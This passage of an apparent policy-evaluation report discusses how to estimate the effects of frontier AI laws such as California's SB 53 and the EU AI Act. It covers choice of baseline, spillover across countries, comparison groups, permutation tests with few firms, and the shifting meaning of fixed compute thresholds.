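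California's legislators, like New York's, acknowledged that they were building on existing practice. In SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, they found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of writing, using and publishing safety frameworks, but that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient.

### How far companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

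The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, with an average of 17%. (The results section of the paper gives 22.9%, but it also reports that eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks, which makes an average that high impossible.) Companies did best on marking AI-made content, with an average of 92%, partly because those with no image or audio models met the indicators automatically.

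These figures describe one date, and nobody had scored the companies on the same indicators before they signed. OpenAI may have earned its 83% by changing a great deal after July 2023, or it may already have been doing most of these things. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. The two-month difference is unlikely to explain the 24-point gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to act after signing. Wang and colleagues think the first group's practices probably suited the commitments better from the start.

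Repeating the exercise after SB 53 wouldn't give a clean before-and-after comparison either. Wang and colleagues gave credit only for what companies had disclosed. SB 53 makes companies disclose more, so their scores could rise even if their internal practices stayed the same. Some indicators also concern each company's flagship model, which would be a different model by then.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, took a stricter approach to the frameworks that twelve companies published after Seoul, using 65 weighted criteria to compare the text with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Anthropic had scored 80% on the White House commitments, but the two studies measure different things, so the lower score doesn't mean its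 practices got worse. For the same reason, an evaluator can't take the "before" score from one study and the "after" score from the other.

The companies' record on the Seoul deadline was also mixed. The Midas Project (2025), an advocacy group, judged that most of the sixteen original signatories had not kept every part of their promise. An evaluator therefore can't use the Seoul commitments alone as the counterfactual. The evaluator has to estimate what companies would have done without a law, which may be much less than they promised.

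### The choice of baseline

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator scores developers' safety practices out of 100. The average is 40 before anyone proposes a law, 65 a year before the law applies and 70 after it applies. The estimate of the law's effect depends on which earlier score is the baseline:

```
baseline a year before the law applies:  70 − 65 =  5 points
baseline before any proposal:            70 − 40 = 30 points
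```

The five-point estimate leaves out changes that companies made early because they expected the law. The 30-point estimate counts every improvement after the first proposal as an effect of the law, including changes that companies made for their customers or their own staff.

Suppose that 15 of the first 25 points came from commitments that companies would have made and kept anyway. The score would then have reached 55 without the law:

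```
effect = 70 − 55 = 15 points
       = 10 from anticipatory compliance + 5 after that
```

Even with perfect measurements of 40, 65 and 70, the evaluator cannot calculate the 15, because nobody can observe the 55. Averaging the two estimates would give 17.5 points, which is close in this example only by luck.

### Laws that prevent a decline

The 15-point answer assumes that companies would have kept their voluntary commitments. If competition had instead led them to cut back, so that the score without the law slipped to 50, the law's effect would be larger:

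| | Before any proposal | A year before the law applies | After it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the law | 40 | 65 | 70 |
| Score without the law | 40 | 55 | 50 |
| Effect of the law | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Between the last two readings, the measured score rises by only five points, while the law's effect doubles from 10 points to 20. Half of that increase comes from cuts that companies would have made without the law. The law can have a benefit even when the score falls. If the final score were 60 instead of 70, practices would be worse than at the previous reading but still ten points better than without the law.

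Companies have weakened their voluntary commitments. Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. This implied that it would pause if necessary, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its thresholds for dangerous capabilities had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company would find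 the policy's strictest requirements very hard to meet. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report a further argument, that a company that pauses alone may lose its lead to less careful ones.

An evaluator who compared Anthropic's written promises before and after it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy would find a sharp decline, but one who compared the safeguards in use might find no change. Williams and Freund point out that the company kept its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones. The old policy also let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy.

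The change came less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, so a simple before-and-after study of pause commitments would find that they weakened under the law. Anthropic didn't blame SB 53 in its published reasons, and it complained that governments had done too little. The law allowed the change because developers may revise their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so an evaluator who follows only the Responsible Scaling Policy would miss the document most closely tied to the law.

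Other companies have made similar changes. Stelling and colleagues found that between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced the names of the internal councils that oversaw its framework with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues caution that the companies' practices may not have changed with the wording. According to *Silent Revision* (2026), the EU and California look only at the revised document, so an evaluator has to keep earlier versions to notice such revisions.

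The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives grades from either side of SB 53's start. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators. Among the five American developers, the overall grades changed as follows:

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |

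The law may have helped even though a simple comparison suggests that it achieved nothing or made things worse, because the grades might have fallen further without it. The index cannot rule this out. Part of the change may also come from the grading, since the institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer since the winter, and xAI had stopped answering its survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns.

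The index also contains some evidence that the laws influenced what companies published. As the American and European deadlines approached, all five developers published fuller frameworks. Over a similar period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. SB 53 requires a framework but no pledge to pause, so companies may have kept up what the law covers and cut back elsewhere. But a simpler explanation is that a longer document costs a company much less than a pause.

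### Ways to narrow the estimate

An evaluator can report results from several baselines. For SB 53, these might include mid-2023, the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. If all three give similar estimates, early reactions probably matter little. If most of the improvement occurred between two of these dates, the evaluator knows which months to investigate.

The true effect can still fall outside the range of estimates, which in the example runs from 5 to 30 points. If practices would have fallen to a score of 30 without the law, its effect is 40 points, more than either baseline can show. An earlier baseline also leaves more time for outside events to affect the comparison. Anthropic describes the language models of September 2023 as essentially chat interfaces, whereas its models can now write and run code and carry out long tasks. A 2023 score is also hard to reconstruct because, as Wang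 and colleagues found, companies often remove old documents from their websites.

The choice of baseline would be less arbitrary if evaluators knew when companies first had good reason to expect a law. For California there are many candidate dates. In 2024 the legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. The same month, he asked experts for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* as a draft in March 2025 and in final form in June (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025, passed the Senate on 28 May and the Assembly on 12 September, and was signed on 29 September (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025).

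Companies' expectations of regulation probably rose with SB 1047, fell with the veto and rose again during 2025. They also had to guess what the final law would contain. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that an earlier version of SB 53 required outside audits for some systems, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. A developer that arranged an audit in mid-2025 may have been complying early with a requirement that the final law did not include.

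A well-chosen date can rule out some claims. Anthropic can't have written its 2023 framework in response to SB 53, which didn't exist yet. It could still have been responding to the EU, where the European Parliament had already proposed rules for models of this kind. The date also doesn't show that companies made their later changes because of the bill, though the content of those changes is a better clue. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover risks from a developer's internal use of its own models, and Google DeepMind has added internal use to its framework. If several developers had made that addition soon after it appeared in the bill, while ignoring equally useful measures that the bill left out, the bill would be a likely cause. One addition by one company is much weaker evidence, especially because researchers were also worried about internal use.

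Internal documents are the best evidence of why a company acted. Anthropic says it developed filters against chemical and biological misuse to comply with its own policy, and it activated them in May 2025, while SB 53 was still a bill. Planning papers from 2024 could confirm this. If they mentioned only the company's policy, the filters would belong in the counterfactual, as something that would have happened without the law, but if they mentioned coming laws, at least part of the improvement might be anticipatory compliance.

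Documents can also show that a company considered cutting back a practice but didn't. Suppose they show that managers planned to reduce outside testing and dropped the idea after the company's lawyers pointed to SB 53. This wouldn't appear in any public score, but it would be good evidence that the law had kept the practice in place. It wouldn't be proof, because the managers might have changed their minds anyway, and people often write such documents with lawyers and future readers in mind.

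Few evaluators will be able to see these papers unless a regulator or a court obtains them. SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years the unredacted originals of documents they publish under the law, but not budgets, legal advice or board discussions. It also doesn't cover the period before 2026, when the developers decided how to prepare.

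## Finding a comparison group for laws with worldwide effects

An evaluator who can't see a developer's internal documents can still look for companies or countries that the law doesn't cover. A good comparison group would also help separate the law's effects from those of new model generations, because any improvement that both groups share would cancel out. For frontier AI, a group unaffected by the law is hard to find.

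### One model for every country

A comparison needs parallel trends and no early reaction to the law. When a policy's effects cross borders, *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) adds that at least some members of the comparison group must be far enough away that the policy doesn't affect them.

AI laws make that condition difficult to meet. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer usually trains one and serves it in every country. If the developer removes dangerous biology papers from the training data to satisfy the EU, its American users also get a model with less knowledge of biology. Better security for the model's weights and longer testing before release would likewise affect the model everywhere.

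The Commission's enforcement powers give developers good reason to take the EU's rules seriously. Two days before those powers began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had explained how its safety, security and transparency work fits the EU's Code of Practice. If OpenAI changes that work to follow the Code, the changes will probably reach users everywhere.

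A developer can comply with some rules locally, such as by adding a filter for European users only or leaving a feature out of its European app. An evaluator could look for these differences by sending the same requests to the same model from Paris and Chicago on the same day. But if the answers match, the law may have changed nothing, or it may have changed the model for everyone.

### How spillover shrinks the estimate

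In a hypothetical example, better training methods would have lowered the share of harmful requests that models answer by three percentage points everywhere. An EU law lowers it by another six points in Europe, for a total fall of nine. The share elsewhere falls by three points if developers change only their European service, by seven if they carry over part of the change, and by nine if they serve one model worldwide. The three-point trend cancels out in the subtraction:

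```
estimate = effect in the EU − spillover elsewhere

European service only:   −6 − 0    = −6 points
part of it carried over: −6 − (−4) = −2 points
one model worldwide:     −6 − (−6) =  0 points
```

The law's effect in Europe is six points in all three cases, but the estimate shrinks towards zero as more of the effect spills over. In the last case, the estimate is zero even though the law has done the most good worldwide. A simple before-and-after difference would overstate the effect, because it would attribute all nine points to the law.

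An evaluator could correct the estimate by finding out what fraction of the effect, s, had reached the comparison group:

```
effect = estimate / (1 − s)
```

An estimate of −2 points means the law's effect was −2 if none of it spilled over to the comparison group, −6 if two thirds did and −20 if nine tenths did. If all of it spilled over, the estimate is zero whatever the effect was, so the estimate cannot be corrected.

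Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose a developer moves its safety staff to the European service and neglects the rest, so that the share elsewhere is two points higher than it would have been. The estimate is then −6 − 2 = −8 points.

Butts suggests that spillover may explain why researchers reached different conclusions about Empowerment Zones, an American programme that encourages businesses to move to poor neighbourhoods. One group compared the zones with neighbourhoods that had applied unsuccessfully, which were typically far away, and found significant reductions in poverty. Another compared them with areas within 1,000 feet of a zone and found no significant effect. If the nearby areas also benefited, the second comparison would have subtracted part of the programme's effect.

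Researchers can deal with spillover by leaving the nearest areas out of the comparison group. With AI models, distance is commercial rather than geographical, and a developer that sells the same model everywhere has no distant customers. More elaborate methods also need a comparison group with some unaffected members. *Three's a crowd* (2026) proposes a way to estimate a policy's effect and its spillover separately, but the method works only if part of the comparison group was exposed to neither. The synthetic control method builds a comparison from a weighted average of several units. According to *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019), its bias can be much larger than that of difference-in-differences if the spillover reaches the units with the most weight. For an AI law, the developers most similar to the regulated ones are probably also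 the most likely to copy them. Studies of the GDPR face spillover as well.

### Late and missing releases in Europe

Release dates are one outcome that can still differ between countries when the model is the same. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to their release in the United States. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

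The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason in each of 68 cases. (The total appears to count a model twice if it was late in both places, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26.) They tentatively attributed 56 cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies trained on personal data, and it seemed to affect images, audio and video more than text.

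Companies often blame late launches on the AI Act and the EU's data protection and digital markets rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had caused any delays. However, the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of GovAI's data, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, almost three months after the data end (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

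The UK may be a useful comparison for the next few years because it is outside the AI Act but has data protection law similar to the EU's. If delayed releases became more common in the EU after August 2026 but not in the UK, the Act would be a plausible cause. GovAI found no public release that reached either market late or not at all in the first five months of 2026, so the comparison would start from a low baseline. But the two markets could already differ for other reasons. GovAI thinks the EU's higher rate of delays reflects stricter enforcement and slower guidance on data protection. It also suggests that American national security concerns may now limit European access more than regulation does, after US export controls led Anthropic to pull its Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos.

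The data measure the gap between release dates, so they miss any delay that affects everyone. If a developer spent an extra month on tests for the EU and held the model back worldwide, the gap would be zero. A gap can also apply to only some kinds of access. Europeans waited 71 days for the web app of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, but European software developers could build on the model from the same day as American ones.

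Release dates are also a poor measure of safety. During a 71-day delay, a company might fix a dangerous flaw, or it might only wait for its lawyers and then release the same model. To learn whether the delay made anyone safer, an evaluator would have to compare the American and European versions of the model, or the harm to people with and without access to it.

### A law with thousands of regulated people

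A comparison is easier when a law covers many people and leaves out many similar people. By the end of 2025, 26 American states had passed laws on AI-generated content in elections. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) collected material from the websites, emails and X accounts of 12,977 candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025. They scored each campaign with AI detectors, from 0 (no AI-generated content) to 1 (all AI-generated content). Average scores in 2024 were around 0.06 for most types of race.

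They then compared candidates within the same state and year using two-way fixed effects, a form of difference-in-differences for many groups and dates. Leaving out some adjustments, the model is:

```
AI score = state effect + year effect
           + b × (1 if the state's law is in force, otherwise 0)
           + effects of party, funding, incumbency and so on
```

The state effect removes lasting differences between, say, Texas and Vermont. The year effect removes whatever changed everywhere at once, including the arrival of better AI models, which candidates in every state could use. This step is hard to repeat in studies of frontier developers. The law's estimated effect, b, comes from 14 states whose legal position changed during the study.

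| Candidates | Estimated effect (b) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.018 | −0.059 to +0.023 |
| Federal | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | −0.026 | −0.076 to +0.024 |
| Municipal | +0.010 | −0.061 to +0.081 |

Gueorguieva and colleagues found no overall association, and they caution that even the federal result isn't evidence that the laws changed candidates' behaviour. The federal result looks fragile because 938 of the federal candidates in the dataset ran in 2024 and only 18 ran in the other two years, so very few states allow a before-and-after comparison of federal candidates. The overall result also doesn't rule out large effects. Relative to the average score of about 0.06, the interval includes effects ranging from removing nearly all AI content to increasing it by a third.

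A simpler regression, which relied more on differences between states, gave estimates in the opposite direction. Candidates' scores were about 6% higher under disclosure laws than under no law, and about 15% higher under outright bans. Perhaps legislators were more likely to act where campaigns already used more AI. An evaluator with only this comparison might have concluded that the laws backfired.

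The study also measures more than the laws restrict. Most of the laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, often only in the last few months before an election, whereas the score counts any detectable AI use, including a candidate's biography polished by a chatbot. Suppose 5% of AI-generated campaign content is deceptive and a law eliminates half of the deceptive content. The average score would fall from 0.06 to 0.0585, a change far too small for this study to detect.

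Of the 26 laws, 24 require a label and only two impose a ban, so most don't require candidates to use less AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues found no labels on 505 images from X that their detector had flagged as AI-made, and only one website that mentioned AI-generated content. They didn't judge which items were deceptive, so we can't tell how many of the unlabeled ones broke a law. They also left out video, where a faked speech would be most likely to appear.

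### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to them. The ban was sudden, so people had little time to prepare, and it applied only in Italy, so users in neighbouring countries could still use the same service. It was also short enough for an evaluator to compare the weeks before and after without several generations of models in between. Few AI rules come closer to a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that separates similar people into groups almost as an experiment would.

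Even so, the studies disagree. All of those below except the last used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code:

| Study | Comparison countries | Period | Main result for Italian programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | Other European countries | Days around the ban | Output fell by about 50% for two working days, then recovered |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and four after | No significant overall change in output; less experienced users produced more |
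| Bonabi and colleagues | France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during and four after | Productivity fell by 6.4% |
| Washington University in St. Louis | Not GitHub: share prices of Italian firms | The month of the ban | The ban hurt firms' productivity |

The first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), covered about 8,000 professional users and attributed the quick recovery to people getting around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced it with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a study of more than 36,000 users in which the large fall disappeared. Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days of the block, possibly because they were no longer losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

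In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 users and found that beginners gained the most productivity from having ChatGPT, nearly the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short, because programmers plan, write, test and revise code over weeks. This may explain part of the disagreement, but the studies also measured different things. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a user did anything productive on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues combined counts of new projects, code changes and proposed changes.

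A longer study period captures more of the effect, but also more unrelated changes. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, during the "before" period in Bonabi and colleagues' study. Their comparison can account for this because French and Portuguese programmers got the new model at the same time. A study of Italy alone would have mixed the effect of losing ChatGPT with the effect of getting a much better version.

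The ban also did not cut off all access to AI tools. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden rise in Italian searches for virtual private networks, which can make users appear to be in another country, and in the use of Tor, a network that hides users' locations. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout. The studies therefore estimate the effect of making one popular tool harder to reach. Losing all such tools might have had a much larger effect.

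Investors' reactions provide a different measure. *A cautionary tale* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2023) describes a study that compared the stock market values of Italian firms during the ban. Share prices can respond within hours, so they suit a short event, but they reflect what investors expected rather than what firms produced.

None of this shows whether the ban protected anyone's privacy, which was its purpose, but it does show that comparing countries can work when a regulator switches off a service in one of them. A rule that makes developers train safer models doesn't separate affected countries from unaffected ones as clearly.

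### Developers outside the rules

If countries make poor comparison groups for such a rule, an evaluator might compare developers instead. Companies that refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice seem an obvious comparison group. The Code had 29 signatories by February 2026, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Besides Meta, the companies that did not sign include Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopaedia article.

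The AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign the Code. For signatories, the European Commission has said it will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. Comparing the transparency scores of signatories and non-signatories would therefore estimate the effect of signing rather than the effect of the Act. Companies also chose whether to sign. Meta, which did not sign, already stood out in GovAI's data, most of which come from before the Code existed, so its later behaviour is a doubtful guide to what Google or Anthropic would have done without signing.

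Chinese developers are less exposed to EU and Californian law, but they must follow Chinese rules, and the AI Act also applies to them if they offer their models in the EU. CEPS (2026) describes their open models as close to the frontier, much cheaper to train and less well safeguarded. Weaker safeguards alone wouldn't rule them out as a comparison group, but their models may also improve at a different pace. A model that answers 60% of harmful requests can improve by 30 percentage points with well-known methods, while one that answers 5% can improve by at most five.

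Firms below a law's size limits are probably the best of the three comparison groups for California. eTrade for all notes that SB 53 covers models trained above a certain amount of computation. An American company with a smaller model can therefore work under the same courts, in the same labour market and with similar customers, but without the law's main duties. However, small firms often build products on large developers' models and inherit their safeguards, so the law's effects spill over to them too. Small firms can also easily copy a published safety framework, and a firm that expects to outgrow the limit has a reason to comply early.

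### Twenty ways to divide six firms

Even if an evaluator overcomes all these problems and finds three regulated developers and three suitable unregulated ones, six firms may be too few to tell the law's effect from chance.

A permutation test asks how often a difference as large as the observed one would arise if the law did nothing and someone had handed out the label "regulated" at random. The evaluator works out the difference for every possible way of assigning the labels, and the p-value is the share of assignments that give a result at least as extreme as the real one. With six firms, three of them regulated, the number of assignments is:

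```
6! / (3! × 3!) = 720 / 36 = 20

smallest one-sided p-value = 1/20 = 0.05
```

*Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956) applies the same calculation to a test of a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. With three cups of each kind, she would sort them all correctly by luck once in 20 attempts. Fisher thought six cups were too few to rule out luck at that level, so he used eight, four of each kind, which can be sorted in 70 ways.

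In a hypothetical example, the share of harmful requests that models answer falls by 9, 8 and 6 percentage points at three regulated firms and by 5, 4 and 2 points at three unregulated firms. There are 20 ways to assign three of the six firms to the regulated group, and the actual assignment gives that group the largest average fall, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, the lowest possible with these group sizes. If the firm with the 6-point fall had been unregulated and the firm with the 5-point fall regulated, two of the 20 assignments would give an average fall at least as large as the actual one, and the p-value would be 0.10.

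That test is one-sided and can detect only improvement. An evaluator who also wants to know whether the law made things worse has to count large differences in both directions, as the formula in *Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) does. Swapping the groups in any assignment gives an equally large difference in the opposite direction, so the smallest possible p-value rises to 0.10.

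| Regulated and unregulated firms | Possible assignments | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | 6 | 0.167 |
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 5 and 3 | 56 | 0.018 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.014 |

Sending each model another 10,000 requests would make the six measurements more precise, but there would still be only 20 possible assignments. By contrast, there are more than 900 billion ways to choose 14 states out of 50. *Which Policy Works, and Where?* (2026) uses a smoothed version of the test that accounts for the size of the differences as well as their rank. This can help when there are few assignments, though six firms still provide very little information.

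The test also assumes that any of the firms could have been the regulated ones. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) notes that permutation methods need stronger assumptions than other methods about how treatment was assigned, and *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) warns that they perform poorly when the treated groups are systematically larger or smaller than the rest. Frontier AI laws select developers partly by size, so the regulated firms will always be larger than comparison firms below the limits.

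## Compute thresholds and the changing set of regulated models

The compute thresholds in frontier AI laws also determine which models an evaluator has to study. The EU and California both set a threshold for training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model. Both thresholds have stayed fixed while more models exceed them every year, so an "after" measurement may cover a very different group of models from the "before" measurement.

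### What each threshold triggers

The AI Act has a stricter tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", defined as those with "high impact capabilities". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Uuk (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the provider must then evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. These requirements also apply to open-weight models in this tier, whose providers otherwise have lighter duties.

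A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold can still contest the presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its number of parameters and the size of its training data (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). Even models that a company never releases may be covered (Andrš, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, 2026), so outsiders can't compile a complete list of regulated models.

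California's line is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and it applies to developers that have trained such a model or started to. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the text of the law, which has two tiers:

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 | Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents, make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
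| The same, with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | All of the above, plus publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments, and report to the state on risks from internal use |

The revenue limit includes affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory owned by a large company can be in the upper tier. Revenue alone does not bring even a large company under the rules. The penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote names only developers in the upper tier.

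The Commission can itself change the European threshold through a delegated act, which updates details of a law without reopening it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, calls for 10^26. The Commission put a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April, it had not committed to an update, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The July 2026 amendments in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* did not change Article 51, and the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July still sets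 the threshold at 10^25.

In California, only the Legislature can change the definitions (Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*). According to the California Assembly, an earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust who was covered, but legislators removed that power and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It accepted public comments for its first review until June 2026 (California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*).

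### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI has identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might have been. The list stops in mid-2025, so 33 is a minimum.

Brookings states that no current model meets California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which it describes as several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Epoch's estimates contradict this. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, seven months before California enacted SB 53, and Epoch estimates that its training took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch rates this estimate as high-precision, and Grok-3 would fall below the threshold only if the estimate were more than four times too high. Epoch's estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but it is speculative, and the model could be on either side of the threshold. Even GPT-4, from 2023, was within a factor of five of the threshold. Brookings also counts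 five to eight companies as covered by the law. If no finished model exceeded the threshold, that would be possible only if all of those companies had started training one that would.

Two forecasts from spring 2025 give rough numbers for late 2026: *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The first covers both thresholds, and the 10^25 figures below for 2025 and 2026 are calculated from its growth rates.

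| Date | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 23 | 0 |
| End of 2025 | about 45 | about 10 (Epoch AI) |
| End of 2026 | about 77 | about 30 (Epoch AI) |
| End of 2028 | 165 | 81 (*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*) |
| Start of 2030 | No forecast | more than 200 (Epoch AI) |

The forecast for 10^25 looks about right so far. Epoch had counted 24 models by the end of 2024 and 33 in mid-2025, and the count of 33 falls between the forecasts for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. The forecasts for 10^26 are less certain, and Epoch's alternative scenarios range from 10 to 80 models by the start of 2027.

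These figures only approximate the number of models that a law covers. Epoch counts training runs, so it treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, since the company built R1 by training V3 further, but a regulator might count them separately. The totals also include retired models, such as all five Claude models on Epoch's list.

### How a fixed line changes its meaning

Training with a given amount of compute gets cheaper as chips improve. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million by 2029, a fall of about 28% a year. Many smaller developers will therefore be able to afford training runs that reach a compute threshold only the richest could reach when legislators chose it.

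Meanwhile, the leading developers keep increasing their own training runs. Epoch's forecast assumes that the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. If t is the number of years since the largest run was exactly at the line:

```
line as a share of the largest run = 1 / 4.6^t

after 1 year:   1 / 4.6  = 22%
after 2 years:  1 / 21   =  5%
after 3 years:  1 / 97   =  1%
```

At this pace, a rule written for the largest models will, three years later, also cover models trained with a hundredth of the compute of the largest models at that time. Even descriptions of the frontier go out of date quickly. In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described 10^26 FLOP as above the frontier, a month after Grok-3 had passed it.

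But a model at the line doesn't become less capable in absolute terms. Better data and training methods get more capability out of each operation, and researchers use the term "effective compute" for training compute adjusted for such gains. If methods became twice as efficient every year (a round number for illustration), a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would after two years match an older one trained with 2 × 10^25:

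```
effective compute = FLOP × gain in efficiency
                  = 5 × 10^24 × 2^2
                  = 2 × 10^25
```

The newer model would be below the EU's threshold and the older one above it, even though they were equally capable. Over time, a fixed threshold can therefore cover more models that are far behind the frontier and still miss models that would have seemed dangerous when the law was written.

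### Capability gains below the line

Developers can also make a model more capable without much additional training compute, for example through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The EU partly accounts for this. When the Commission decides whether a distilled model is a general-purpose model, it counts the original model's compute as well as the distilled model's own, according to Technology's Legal Edge. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs may not fit that description, and its developer might not know how much compute the larger model took.

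Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, counts towards California's total. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations exceeds the threshold if its developer adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, but stays below it if the developer gets a similar improvement from 5 × 10^24. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model is presumed to become the provider of a systemic-risk model only if the modification uses more than a third of 10^25 FLOP (Pinsent Masons). When the AI Office set this limit, it assumed that no existing modification was that large.

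Computation at the time of use doesn't count as training at all. A model might solve a hacking task in 20% of attempts. If a user can check whether an attempt worked and runs the model ten times, the chance of at least one success is much higher, assuming that the attempts are independent:

```
1 − 0.8^10 = 0.89, or 89%
```

Models can also work for longer on a single answer. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used less than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, to train o1-mini, the small reasoning model that set a capability record in September 2024. An evaluator who studied only models above that threshold might have left out the most capable model at the time.

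### The composition effect

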